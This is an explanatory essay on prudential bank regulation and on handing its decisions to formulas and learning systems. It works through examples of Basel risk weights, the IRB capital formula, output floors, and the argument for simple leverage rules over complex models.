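# Delegating prudential financial regulation to algorithms and learning systems

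## What bank regulators decide and what it means to delegate it

Prudential regulation is the rules and oversight meant to keep banks and other financial firms solvent (owning more than they owe) and liquid (able to pay what falls due today). Rules on how firms treat their customers are a separate field. Britain's prudential regulator is the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England. In the United States, several agencies share the job, including the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. Many of the rules they apply come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees on international standards for bank capital. Regulators have used formulas for part of this work for decades, and software could now take over much more of it.

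### Why banks have supervisors

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment and lends most of the money out for years. If enough depositors want their money back at once, the bank has to sell assets in a hurry, and even a bank with good loans can fail that way. Deposit guarantees make such runs less likely. The British guarantee has covered deposits up to £120,000 since 1 December 2025, according to the Bank of England's *Why do we regulate banks?*; the previous limit was £85,000. But a guarantee also leaves depositors with little reason to care what the bank does with their money, so regulators have to monitor the bank instead.

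A bank's owners will not watch it closely enough to protect the public, because other people bear most of the damage from a banking crisis. In *Clinical supervision*, a lecture given near the end of a term as head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, Woods (2026) put the average cost of a financial crisis at around 43% of GDP, even if the authorities manage it well. Any such figure depends heavily on how long one assumes the lost output lasts. Woods also argued that bank supervision is much more intrusive than, say, food inspection because bank deposits are both the money people pay each other with and the bank's own debts. A bank supervisor therefore has to care about the company itself, whereas a food inspector can condemn a batch without worrying about what happens to the company.

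Microprudential regulation concerns the soundness of each firm, and macroprudential regulation the stability of the whole system. Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, argued that a system of sound banks can still be unstable. Suppose markets become turbulent and every bank tightens its lending and sells its riskier holdings. This is prudent for one bank acting alone, but if they all do it, prices drop, their remaining holdings lose value, and they must sell again, which is a fire sale. A microprudential supervisor can treat risk as coming from outside the banks, but a macroprudential supervisor has to allow that the banks create some of the risk themselves. In Borio's account, the system also doesn't need every bank to survive, since many failures are too small to hurt the wider economy.

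Microprudential and macroprudential approaches lead to different standards. *Macroprudential frameworks*, a 2014 speech from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compares purely microprudential rules to a single speed limit for cars and trucks in all traffic conditions. A macroprudential authority would require more of the banks whose failure would do the most harm, and would adjust its requirements to the state of the financial system.

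### The decisions at stake

Prudential authorities write the rules, set each bank's capital requirements, grade the bank, order it to fix problems, and deal with it if it fails. Some of these decisions are already close to arithmetic, while others are far from it.

Rule-writing is slow and public. In March 2026 the three US agencies issued proposals on bank capital that withdrew a 2023 attempt. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* describes the years of back and forth that came before. Once the rules exist, most of a bank's capital requirement is calculated. For the largest US banks, part of it depends on a stress test, in which the authorities estimate what a severe hypothetical recession would do to each bank's balance sheet. In September the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes meant to make that test more transparent and the resulting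 requirements less volatile.

Grading banks takes more judgement. US examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (together known as CAMELS), then give it an overall score. A 3 is already unsatisfactory, and the grades affect what a bank may do, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* (2026). The overall score is not an average of the six. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the agencies reported that the management score had influenced overall grades more than any other component between 2000 and 2025. They also cited research finding that the grades contain information that is not readily available from balance sheets or other public material. These findings suggest that the grading would be hard to automate, because management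 is probably the hardest of the six to assess from figures alone.

The agencies have since tried to tie the grades more closely to material financial risk. Their joint council, the FFIEC (2026), finished revising CAMELS on 4 December 2026, but each agency still has to adopt the revision. OCC examiners will keep using the old version until the OCC adopts the new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

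Orders to fix a problem rest on judgement too. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC finalised a definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", which had long been grounds for enforcement without being defined. According to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision*, the agencies declined to put numbers on how likely or how material the harm must be, and told examiners to rely on objective facts and sound reasoning. A regulator that handed this decision to software would have to set those numbers itself or let the software infer them from past cases.

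When a bank fails, the authorities choose whether to sell it, wind it down or rescue it, and who bears the losses. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, rate how well AI suits this and other tasks. They consider how much data there is, whether the rules stay fixed, how clear the objective is, who has the authority to decide, who is accountable for the result, and how bad a mistake would be. They rate the failure of a small bank as fairly tractable because the aim is clear and the consequences are moderate, though data is limited. The failure of a large bank is harder because there are few precedents, the aims are complex, several authorities are involved, and a mistake would do severe harm. In the worst cases, political leaders take charge and may change the law during the crisis, as happened in Switzerland with Credit Suisse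 in 2023.

### Capital in one example

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not owe to anyone. It consists of the money shareholders put in plus the profits the bank has kept, and it is different from the cash the bank holds. Suppose a bank has €100bn of assets, €95bn of deposits and other debts, and €5bn of capital. If its loans lose €3bn, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still cover what it owes, but a €6bn loss would leave it €1bn short.

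The simplest measure of this cushion is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposure, with no adjustment for risk. Exposure includes some commitments that are not on the balance sheet. If this bank has none, its leverage ratio is 5/100, or 5%.

The risk-based ratio uses a risk weight for each asset, which is the percentage of the asset's value that counts towards risk-weighted assets. Say the bank holds €20bn of government bonds with a weight of 0%, €50bn of mortgages at 20% and €30bn of company loans at 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 10 + 30 = €40bn, so its €5bn of capital gives a risk-based ratio of 5/40, or 12.5%.

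Now suppose the supervisor lets the bank use its own models, whose estimates of borrower risk go into a Basel formula that sets the capital requirement. The models bring the average weight on the company loans down to about 67%, so those loans count for €20bn instead of €30bn.

| | Standard weights | Bank's own models |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | €100bn | €100bn |
| Capital | €5bn | €5bn |
| Risk-weighted assets | €40bn | €30bn |
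| Risk-based ratio | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Leverage ratio | 5% | 5% |

The bank looks much safer on one measure and exactly the same on the other, though it has raised no capital and changed none of its loans.

If the supervisor requires a risk-based ratio of 12.5%, the bank now needs only €3.75bn of capital for the same loans and could pay the other €1.25bn to shareholders. Or it could keep the capital and, with the same mix of assets, grow to about €133bn before its risk-based ratio fell back to 12.5%. Its leverage ratio would then be 3.75%. A leverage minimum might stop its growth sooner. From April 2027 India will require 4% of its systemically important banks and 3.5% of the rest, according to Mint's *RBI rolls out tighter capital adequacy norms for banks from April 2027*. A 4% minimum would limit this bank to €125bn of assets.

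Whether the extra lending is a problem depends on whether the models are right, and neither ratio can show whether they are. If the company loans are safer than the standard weight implies, the old rule was making the bank hold capital against risk that wasn't there.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system's output settle a regulatory decision, in law or in practice. A system can also do much less than that, and its role in supervising the same bank could grow in steps. A supervisor might use it to find the documents in which the bank justified its new models. The system might also flag the bank, out of several thousand, because its risk-weighted assets fell by a quarter while its loans stayed the same. It might recommend a response, such as an extra €1bn of capital, and leave a person to sign the order. It might make the decision, with the order taking effect unless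 somebody intervenes. Or it might set the rule itself, choosing the risk weight on company loans for every bank and revising it as new defaults come in.

Woods sees a possible future in which supervisors spend less time on work that technology can standardise or automate, and more on analysing risks and dealing with the banks. A system that finds and flags problems would fit that future. Difficulties begin when the system also recommends what to do. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that the distinction between recommending and deciding, which is clear on paper, will hold in practice. Staff who have seen a system be right many times come to accept its advice. If it presents them with one sensible option and one disastrous one, they may have no real alternative.

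Their argument is a prediction, and they offer no measurements of supervisors at work. But the OCC has the same worry about banks. In November 2026 it issued guidance for examiners on how banks use AI, which warns that a person who just clicks "approve" does not count as real oversight, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). Reviewers need enough information, the authority to intervene and a practical chance to do it, according to the summary in Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). By that standard, a supervisor who signs two hundred recommendations a day has delegated the decision, even if the statute assigns it to the supervisor.

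### Formulas, learning systems and Goodhart's law

How a system works is a separate question from how much authority it has. A fixed formula follows a written rule. Anyone with the balance sheet can redo the leverage calculation, and the answer changes only if the inputs change or somebody amends the rule. A learning system gets its behaviour from data or feedback. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) describes early rule-based software as generally easy to interpret but rigid. Machine learning can classify and predict without anyone spelling out the rules, but its decisions are harder to follow. Its behaviour can also change with each update, so a single test before launch may not be enough. Fixed formulas and learning systems are often used together. For example, a bank can fit a model of defaults to its past loans and then feed the results into a fixed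 capital formula.

Fixed rules, like learning systems, raise the problem of delegation. A leverage minimum already settles whether a bank is in breach, without any machine learning. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the OCC made a related point about banks' own software, that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

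Banks can respond to the number that either kind of system produces. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. This remark became known as Goodhart's law. Central banks had been targeting the measures of the money supply that had tracked incomes and inflation most steadily. The relationships between money, incomes and inflation then broke down, most severely for the measures chosen as targets.

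In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the line a humorous throwaway based on limited observation, so it is better to treat it as a reason to check than as a theorem. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways such failures happen. In bank capital regulation, lower risk weights save the bank money, so it has a reason to prefer models that produce them, and weights that tracked risk well before capital depended on them may track it less well afterwards. Supervisors can add to the problem because, as Goodhart observes, authorities with a target like to show they have met it and may go easy on manipulation that helps them do so.

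### Four views and what divides them

People who favour finer risk formulas would accept the fall from €40bn to €30bn if the bank's models predict defaults well. Those who favour simpler rules would put more trust in the 5%, which did not change. Others would delegate routine supervision to learning systems, which could check the models at every bank and decide the ordinary cases themselves. A fourth group wants AI to assist human supervisors. It could flag this bank and gather the evidence, and a person would decide what to do. These views can overlap, since someone might well want both simple capital rules and highly automated supervision.

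Much of the disagreement is about four questions. Do risk measures stay accurate once banks' capital requirements depend on them? Can anyone state a regulator's goals precisely enough for a learning system to pursue them? Can past data guide policy in a crisis that may be unlike any earlier one? And what happens when supervisors' systems and banks' systems start responding to each other?

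## The case for capital requirements set by ratings and models

The first international standard for bank capital, the Basel Accord of 1988 (Basel I), had only a few risk weights. An ordinary loan to a company had a weight of 100%. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, that meant €8 of capital for every €100 lent, whether the borrower was a thriving multinational or close to bankruptcy. Home mortgages and loans to the governments and banks of rich countries had lower weights. According to *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* (Gordy, 2002), the 8% seemed about right for a typical bank's loans taken together.

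Basel I's capital requirement was wrong for most individual loans. Banks charge more interest on a risky loan than on a safe one, but Basel I required the same amount of capital for both, so the risky loan could give shareholders a better return. Gordy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, describes how banks responded by moving low-risk loans off their balance sheets and keeping the riskier ones. Gordy expected this to continue until the capital required for each loan came closer to matching its risk. This is probably the strongest argument for finer formulas. A crude rule rewards banks for finding the riskiest assets in each class, so a requirement that was right on average at the start soon becomes too low.

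Basel II, which the Basel Committee published in 2004, gave banks two main ways to measure credit risk. Under the standardised approach, many of the risk weights depended on credit rating agencies' grades. A loan to a government rated AA− or better got a weight of 0%, one rated BBB got 50%, and one rated below B− got 150%. The internal ratings-based approach let a bank use its own models if its supervisor agreed. The Committee had already let banks use their own models for trading risk in 1996, but lending is a much bigger part of most banks' business, so Basel II was the first large delegation of prudential judgement to an algorithm.

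In 1999 the Committee studied whether banks could calculate their whole requirement with their own portfolio models. Gordy reports that it accepted that a good model could measure risk more accurately than any fixed rule, but found that the results would not be comparable between banks and that there was too little data to check them. So in Basel II the banks supply the inputs to a formula that the Committee sets. Every bank on the internal approach estimates the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within one year. Banks on the advanced version also estimate the loss given default (LGD), which is the share of the loan they would fail to recover, and how much the borrower will owe at default.

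### Defaults in a very bad year

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans, each with a 1% probability of default (PD). It expects about ten defaults in a typical year, and it can cover them from the interest it charges and from provisions, the money it has set aside for bad loans. It needs capital for years with many more defaults. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes the target as enough capital to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand.

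If the borrowers' defaults were independent, that year would bring about 21 defaults. The Basel formula gives 140, because borrowers share an economy and tend to default together. In a simple example from Gordy, a borrower defaults with probability 2% in a recession, 1% in ordinary times and 0.4% in an expansion. If a recession and an expansion each have a one-in-four chance, the borrower's PD is the average, 1.1%. But a bank with thousands of such borrowers will hardly ever see 1.1% of them default, because the rate will be about 2% in a recession and 0.4% in an expansion.

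The Basel formula has a continuous scale of good and bad years in place of these three. It comes from Robert Merton's 1974 model, in which a company defaults if its assets are worth less than it owes, and from Oldrich Vasicek's extension of that model to a whole portfolio. Take the change in the value of a borrower's assets over a year, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and split it into two parts:

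change in assets = √R × X + √(1 − R) × Z

X is the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and Z is the luck of this borrower alone. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). R is the asset correlation, which ranges from 0, where borrowers' asset values move independently, to 1, where they all move together.

The borrower defaults if the change in assets is below a threshold, chosen so that this happens with probability PD. If N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and G is the inverse of N, the threshold is G(PD), which is −2.33 for a PD of 1%.

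Now suppose the state of the economy is known to be x. The borrower defaults only if Z is low enough to bring the total below the threshold, and the probability of that is

N[(G(PD) − √R × x) / √(1 − R)]

In the one-in-a-thousand year x is −3.09, which is the same as −G(0.999). Putting this into the expression gives the stressed default rate:

N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

Gordy worked out when a regulator can set capital one loan at a time. Once the state of the economy is known, the only remaining uncertainty is each borrower's individual luck, which averages out across a portfolio of very many small loans. The bank's loss then depends on the economy alone. Its one-in-a-thousand loss is the loss in the one-in-a-thousand economy, which is a sum of separate amounts, one for each loan. So the regulator can set the capital for a loan without knowing what else the bank holds. Gordy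 calls this property portfolio invariance and proves that, for this kind of loss target, it requires that no loan make up more than a tiny share of the portfolio and that all borrowers depend on one common factor.

The Basel Committee wanted the property because it judged that anything else would be too complex for most banks and supervisors. It therefore chose the single-factor model, but encouraged banks to use whatever models best suited their own risk management.

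### The full formula and a €100m loan

The capital requirement, as a share of the loan, is

K = LGD × (stressed default rate − PD) × maturity adjustment

Multiplying by loss given default (LGD) turns a default rate into a loss rate. Banks using the advanced version must estimate LGD for a downturn, when collateral sells for less. The Basel Committee subtracts the probability of default (PD) because interest and provisions should already cover the expected loss.

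The Committee fixed the correlation itself, using default records from supervisors in the main industrial countries. For large companies it is very close to

R = 0.12 + 0.12 × exp(−50 × PD)

so it falls from 24% for the safest borrowers towards 12% for the weakest. The reasoning is that a weak company is more likely to fail because of its own problems, and a strong one is likely to fail only if the whole economy does badly. Smaller companies get a correlation up to 4 percentage points lower. Mortgages have a constant 15% and credit-card-type lending 4%. The Basel Committee's *CRE31 IRB approach*, part of the current rulebook, multiplies the correlation by 1.25 for loans to financial firms with at least $100bn of assets and to unregulated ones of any size.

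A loan with several years to run can lose value before any default, because the borrower's credit may get worse. The maturity adjustment allows for this. For a loan of M years it is

(1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

For a one-year loan this equals 1. It is larger for good borrowers, who have further to fall.

Take a €100m loan to a large company, with an LGD of 45% and 2.5 years to run.

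| | PD 1% | PD 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Stressed default rate | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in the stressed year (× 45%) | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Less expected loss | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| Unexpected loss | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity adjustment | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital requirement (K) | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight (K ÷ 8%) | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital | €7.39m | €5.57m |

The risk weights match the figures of 92.32% and 69.61% in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), an annex to the Basel II text. Halving the probability of default reduces the capital requirement by about a quarter.

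Under Basel I, this loan required €8m of capital whatever the PD. The same annex gives a weight of about 30% at a PD of 0.1% and 150% at 5%, so the requirement now ranges from roughly €2.4m to €12m. A bank that replaces loans to safe companies with loans to weak ones must therefore hold more capital, which Basel I did not require.

The current rulebook illustrates the formula with a lower loss given default (LGD) for companies, 40% instead of 45%. The formula multiplies everything else by LGD, so each risk weight falls by a ninth. The Basel Committee's *CRE99 Application guidance* gives risk weights of 82.06% at a 1% probability of default and 61.88% at 0.5%, which mean about €6.6m and €4.9m of capital on the same loan.

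### Errors that honesty would not remove

Banks have an incentive to shade their estimates, but the formula would have problems even if none of them did.

Gordy calls the assumption of a single common factor "empirically untenable". If a bank that lends only in the United States merges with one that lends only in Europe, the combined bank is better diversified and needs less capital than the two did apart, unless the two economies always move together. The formula still adds the two requirements together. It can also require too little capital, which is more dangerous. In the model, once the state of the world economy is given, nothing that happens in Spain alone can raise the default rate of Spanish borrowers. A requirement that suits a broadly diversified international bank may therefore be too low for one that lends only in Spain.

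Gordy found no simple correction for this, but defended the model on the grounds that Basel I had the same flaw and supervisors had applied it to an enormous range of banks. He also argued that many of the banks using credit models at the time assumed a single factor in practice. He offered this defence only for the near to medium term and thought regulators might eventually have to turn to fuller models, but the single factor is still in the rulebook more than twenty years later.

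Concentration is a separate problem. A bank whose only loan is the €100m loan with a PD of 1% holds €7.39m of capital but loses €45m if the borrower defaults. It therefore has a 1% chance of failing each year, ten times the chance that the Committee was aiming for. Real banks are far less concentrated, but the error can still be large for safe borrowers. Gordy calculated that losses on a portfolio of 200 equal A-rated loans would exceed 0.72% of the portfolio only one year in 200, twice the 0.36% that the large-portfolio approximation gives. For 200 loans to BB-rated companies, which default more often, the approximation was less than a tenth too low.

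Gordy proposed fixing this problem with an extra charge based on how unevenly a bank's loans are spread. In a test on an invented portfolio of 600 loans of very different sizes, the result was within about 0.02 percentage points of a full simulation. The Basel Committee included a charge of this kind in its 2001 proposals but left it out of the final formula. Instead, banks have to manage concentration themselves, and supervisors have to step in if they don't. A person therefore still has to judge whether a bank has lent too much to one borrower or one industry.

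Good borrowers also default too rarely for a bank to estimate their PD precisely. If a bank has ten years of records on 120 highly rated companies, it has 1,200 company-years of data, possibly without a single default. Assuming defaults are independent, the chance of seeing none is about 55% if the true PD is 0.05%, and still about 5% if it is 0.25%. The bank could honestly report either PD, but in the Basel II annex the lower one gives a risk weight of about 20% and the higher one 49%. Correlation between defaults makes the problem worse, since ten good years provide little evidence about a bad one.

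Gordy expected the quality of PD estimates to be the biggest empirical problem for supervisors. The Basel Committee made some allowance for this by choosing the 99.9% target, partly as a margin for errors in banks' estimates, and by setting a minimum PD, which is now 0.05% for companies. These measures apply to every bank, so they do not help a supervisor identify a bank whose estimates are too low.

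### Capital requirements in a recession

Under a formula that responds to risk, banks need more capital when risk rises, which is usually when capital is hardest to raise. Suppose a bank has lent €100m to companies with a PD of 1% and has exactly the required €7.39m of capital. A recession begins, and the bank raises its PD estimate to 2%. The risk weight rises to 115% and the requirement to €9.19m. The bank can try to raise another €1.8m from nervous investors, or it can cut its lending to about €80m. If most banks cut their lending, companies that depended on it may fail, and PDs rise again. Economists call such requirements procyclical, because they amplify the ups and downs of the economy. Borio's warning about banks that are each being prudent applies here, and the capital rules themselves push the banks in the same direction. In a boom the effect reverses, and the same capital supports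 more and more lending.

Under Basel I's flat risk weights, loan losses still reduce a bank's capital in a recession, but the requirement on the remaining loans stays at 8%.

Defenders can answer that the Committee never meant PDs to swing so much. The formula calls for an average PD under normal business conditions, and the stress comes from the 99.9% term. An average over many years should move much less than a forecast for next year. Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, also added a capital buffer that authorities can build up in good times and release in bad ones. Both measures help, but requirements can't stay steady through a recession and also closely track how risky the loans have become. How much harm procyclicality does depends on how quickly banks revise their estimates, which the formula alone doesn't determine.

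### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

The 99.9% target is an example of value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small, stated probability. It marks where the worst years begin but doesn't measure how bad they get. In such a year, one bank's losses might exceed its capital by €1m and another's by €10bn, even though both banks had the same value-at-risk. Shareholders lose everything in both cases, but a deposit insurer has to pay far more when the second bank fails.

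Value-at-risk can also make diversification look dangerous. Suppose a bank makes a €100m loan that has a 0.6% chance of defaulting, in which case the bank would lose the full amount. At the 99% level, the loan's value-at-risk is zero, because the chance of default is less than 1%. If the bank adds a second, identical loan that defaults independently of the first, the chance that at least one defaults is about 1.2%, so the value-at-risk rises to €100m.

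Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 1%.

| At the 99% level | Value-at-risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Each loan on its own | €0 | €60m |
| The two figures added | €0 | €120m |
| Both loans in one portfolio | €100m | about €100m |

Under expected shortfall, the loans are slightly safer held together than their separate figures suggest, which is sensible. Under value-at-risk, a bank could remove €100m of measured risk by putting the loans in separate units. Gordy describes this kind of manipulation, and also how value-at-risk can fall towards zero as borrowers become more likely to default together, even though the chance of a catastrophic loss rises.

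In 2016 the Basel Committee replaced value-at-risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% in the rules for banks' trading models, because value-at-risk did not capture the risk of extreme losses. If gains and losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. The change matters for portfolios that usually make small gains and occasionally suffer very large losses. Those losses are no easier to estimate under the new measure, because they have the least data.

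The credit formula still uses value-at-risk. Gordy showed that expected shortfall would also work, because each loan's charge would still be independent of the other loans. Charges based on a third measure, expected excess loss, do depend on the other loans. This measure sets capital so that the average loss beyond that capital stays below a chosen limit, which is close to what a deposit insurer cares about. When Gordy calculated charges under this measure separately for A-rated and B-rated loans and averaged them, the result was 16% too high for a portfolio that was half of each. A regulator who wants a formula that works one loan at a time therefore has to give up some goals that might otherwise make more sense.

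### Why defenders keep the models

Few of these objections favour a flat weight. A weight of 100% on every company is also an estimate of risk, but nobody updates it and it is wrong for most borrowers. Basel I's flat weights also included no charge for concentration, and they set each loan's requirement independently of the rest of the portfolio. In its summary of the new British rules, the Prudential Regulation Authority says the framework is meant to be risk-sensitive, so that a bank's requirements reflect the relative risk of what it holds and can be compared with those of other banks.

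The approach is also practical, because a supervisor can calculate the total capital requirement by adding up weighted loans, and most of the checking is of one kind of input, the probabilities of default. Gordy points out that many large banks allocated capital internally loan by loan in the same way, even when they had more sophisticated models. Their managers did not want a profitable loan to become unprofitable because a colleague had lent to someone else.

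The claim about comparability has held up less well. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), which contains Britain's final rules, cites the Basel Committee's 2017 finding of a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated risk weights. Some of that variability may reflect real differences between loans, and banks estimating rare defaults in good faith would also reach somewhat different results. Critics took the finding as a reason to rely on the leverage ratio, but the Basel Committee kept the models and put limits on them.

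### The output floor and the rules in late 2026

The main limit is Basel III's output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. The bank in the earlier example had €40bn of risk-weighted assets on standard weights and €30bn with its own models. Its floor is €29bn, so it could use the €30bn figure. If better models brought the figure down to €25bn, the bank would have to use €29bn.

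Basel II also had a temporary floor. The Basel Committee set it as a percentage of the capital charge under the 1988 rules, starting at 95% for some banks in the first year and falling to 80% by the third. The new floor is permanent and is based on a more detailed standardised approach.

The floor limits the damage from bad models, but it partly restores the incentives that Basel II was supposed to fix. Once a bank is at the floor, its requirement depends only on standard weights. A loan to an unrated company with a 0.5% probability of default then requires as much capital as a loan to one with a 1% probability, so the bank again has a reason to prefer the riskier borrower.

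The Committee also narrowed what banks may model. They can no longer estimate loss given default for loans to other banks and large companies, and they can't use the internal approach for shares. They still need supervisory approval to model anything else.

The timetable has been delayed. The floor was originally due to reach 72.5% in 2027, according to a 2018 summary by the consultancy Management Solutions. Under a 2024 EU law, it started at 50% in January 2025, is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for some loans, including those to companies without a credit rating. In 2025 the EU postponed the new market-risk rules for a second time, to January 2027.

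Britain's rules take effect on 1 January 2027, a year later than planned, because the Prudential Regulation Authority was unsure when other countries would act. The 72.5% floor phases in until 2030, according to Regnology's *What is Basel 3.1?*. Banks cannot use the new internal models for market risk until January 2028. They also lose their probability-of-default models for property loans repaid from rent, and must either use standard risk weights or apply to sort these loans into grades using the supervisor's criteria.

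The United States is moving further away from banks' own models. The largest banks now calculate their requirements twice, once with standard weights and once with models, and must meet the stricter result, as Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains. Models can therefore raise a bank's requirement but can't bring it below the standard one. The proposals of March 2026 would end the double calculation and, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, abolish internal models for credit and operational risk. Banks could still model market risk, with no output floor. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), they would need approval and would have to show that the models work for each trading desk.

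The American plan would still make the formulas more detailed. For most banks, for example, the weight on a mortgage would depend on the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The regulators would write the risk weights themselves and rely much less on the banks' own estimates. Federal Reserve staff also estimated that the three proposals together would lower the largest banks' core capital requirements by 4.8%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to publish them, with Michael Barr dissenting.

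On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified that the Fed expected to finalize the proposals shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. If the agencies adopt them as proposed, large American banks will get their credit risk weights from a published table, while their European and British competitors will still calculate many of theirs from their own estimates, subject to the floor.

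## The case for simple rules

Advocates of simple rules would go further than replacing banks' models with a published table. They argue that nobody can measure a bank's risk as finely as the Basel formulas require, and that every extra detail gives banks another way to lower their capital requirements. Many want the leverage ratio, which is not adjusted for risk, to count for at least as much as the risk-based ratio.

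The best-known version of the argument is *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech that two Bank of England officials wrote for a meeting of central bankers. They pointed out that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant. They thought regulators would also do better with a good rule of thumb than with a full calculation.

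Haldane and Madouros based their case on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, where the probabilities are known, as with dice, and uncertainty, where they are unknown and may be unknowable. Under risk, more detail can only help, but Haldane and Madouros placed banking crises under uncertainty because they are rare and differ from one another.

A bank could work out its Basel I ratio with pen and paper. By 2012, Haldane and Madouros estimated, a large bank needed thousands of parameters to calculate the capital required for its loans, and several million once its trading was included. A typical credit model used 20 to 30 years of data, barely one crisis cycle, and a market risk model might use less than five years. A model with so many parameters and so little data tends to overfit, treating chance patterns in the data as lasting ones.

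Detail also makes gaming harder to spot. Banks gamed Basel I by getting rid of their safest loans, but a supervisor could see that from the balance sheet. A bank with thousands of estimates can lower its requirement by revising a few of them, and the supervisor has to redo much of the modelling to notice. (How often banks do this is a question for studies of the estimates they report.)

### Why a cruder model can predict better

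Statisticians split a model's average squared prediction error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the model's estimates are from the truth on average. Variance is how much they change from one sample of data to another, and noise is the part of the error that no model can remove. Adding parameters usually reduces bias and increases variance.

Suppose a bank has two equal-sized groups of borrowers with true default rates of 1% and 2% a year. The bank has to estimate these rates from one year of defaults, which for simplicity are independent. It can estimate a separate rate for each group or a single rate for everybody. The single rate will be around 1.5%, which is about half a percentage point too high for one group and too low for the other, but it draws on twice as much data.

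| Squared error, in squared percentage points | 100 loans per group | 1,000 loans per group |
|---|---|---|
| Single rate: bias² | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Single rate: variance | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| **Single rate: total** | **0.99** | **0.32** |
| **Separate rates: total (all variance)** | **1.48** | **0.15** |

With 100 loans per group, the bank does better to use one default rate for both groups, even though one is riskier. In about 39% of years the safer group would have at least as many defaults as the riskier one, so separate rates would often be misleading. Separate rates become the better choice at about 300 loans per group. Real defaults come in clusters, so a real bank would need more data than that.

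The bank in the example could also estimate both rates and then move each part of the way towards the average, which can beat either method. So the argument is stronger against fitting many parameters freely to a small sample than against complex models built to guard against overfitting.

Haldane and Madouros ran a similar test on real bank failures. They took five measures that stand in for the components of the CAMELS grades, such as the ratio of costs to income for management. They fitted models to random samples of American banks and used each model to predict failures among about 4,300 other banks. With samples of 100, which would contain about five failures, the five-measure model did worse than any of the measures alone, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With samples of 1,000 it beat that assumption, but a single measure of liquid assets still predicted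 better.

### Which ratios gave warning before 2008

Haldane and Madouros also compared the leverage ratio with the risk-based capital ratio, using about 100 banks worldwide that had more than $100bn of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed, meaning they went into resolution or needed government intervention. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a statistically significant gap. Their risk-based ratios had not been significantly different. In a regression on the leverage ratio alone, each extra percentage point was associated with about 30% lower odds of failure.

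In *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2021, first version 2014), Aikman, Galesic and colleagues extended this work to 11 indicators and 116 banks in 25 countries. Of these banks, 42 failed. For each indicator, they looked for the threshold that best separated the failures from the survivors. They scored the indicator by its hit rate (the share of failing banks it caught) minus its false alarm rate (the share of surviving banks it wrongly flagged). A perfect indicator would score 100 points.

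| Indicator, end of 2006 | Warning sign | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | below 4.15% | about 40 |
| Stock market value ÷ total assets | below 10.14% | about 40 |
| Wholesale funding | above $177bn | about 40 |
| Loans ÷ deposits | above 1.42 | about 34 |
| Risk-based capital ratio | below 8.72% | about 22 |
| Net stable funding ratio | below 1.02 | about 14 |

The net stable funding ratio, a Basel III measure, compares a bank's reliable funding with the amount its assets require, weighting each type of asset and funding. It was worse at identifying failing banks than the simple ratio of loans to deposits. The leverage ratio was the best of the balance-sheet capital measures but still far from reliable. It caught 74% of the failing banks and wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors.

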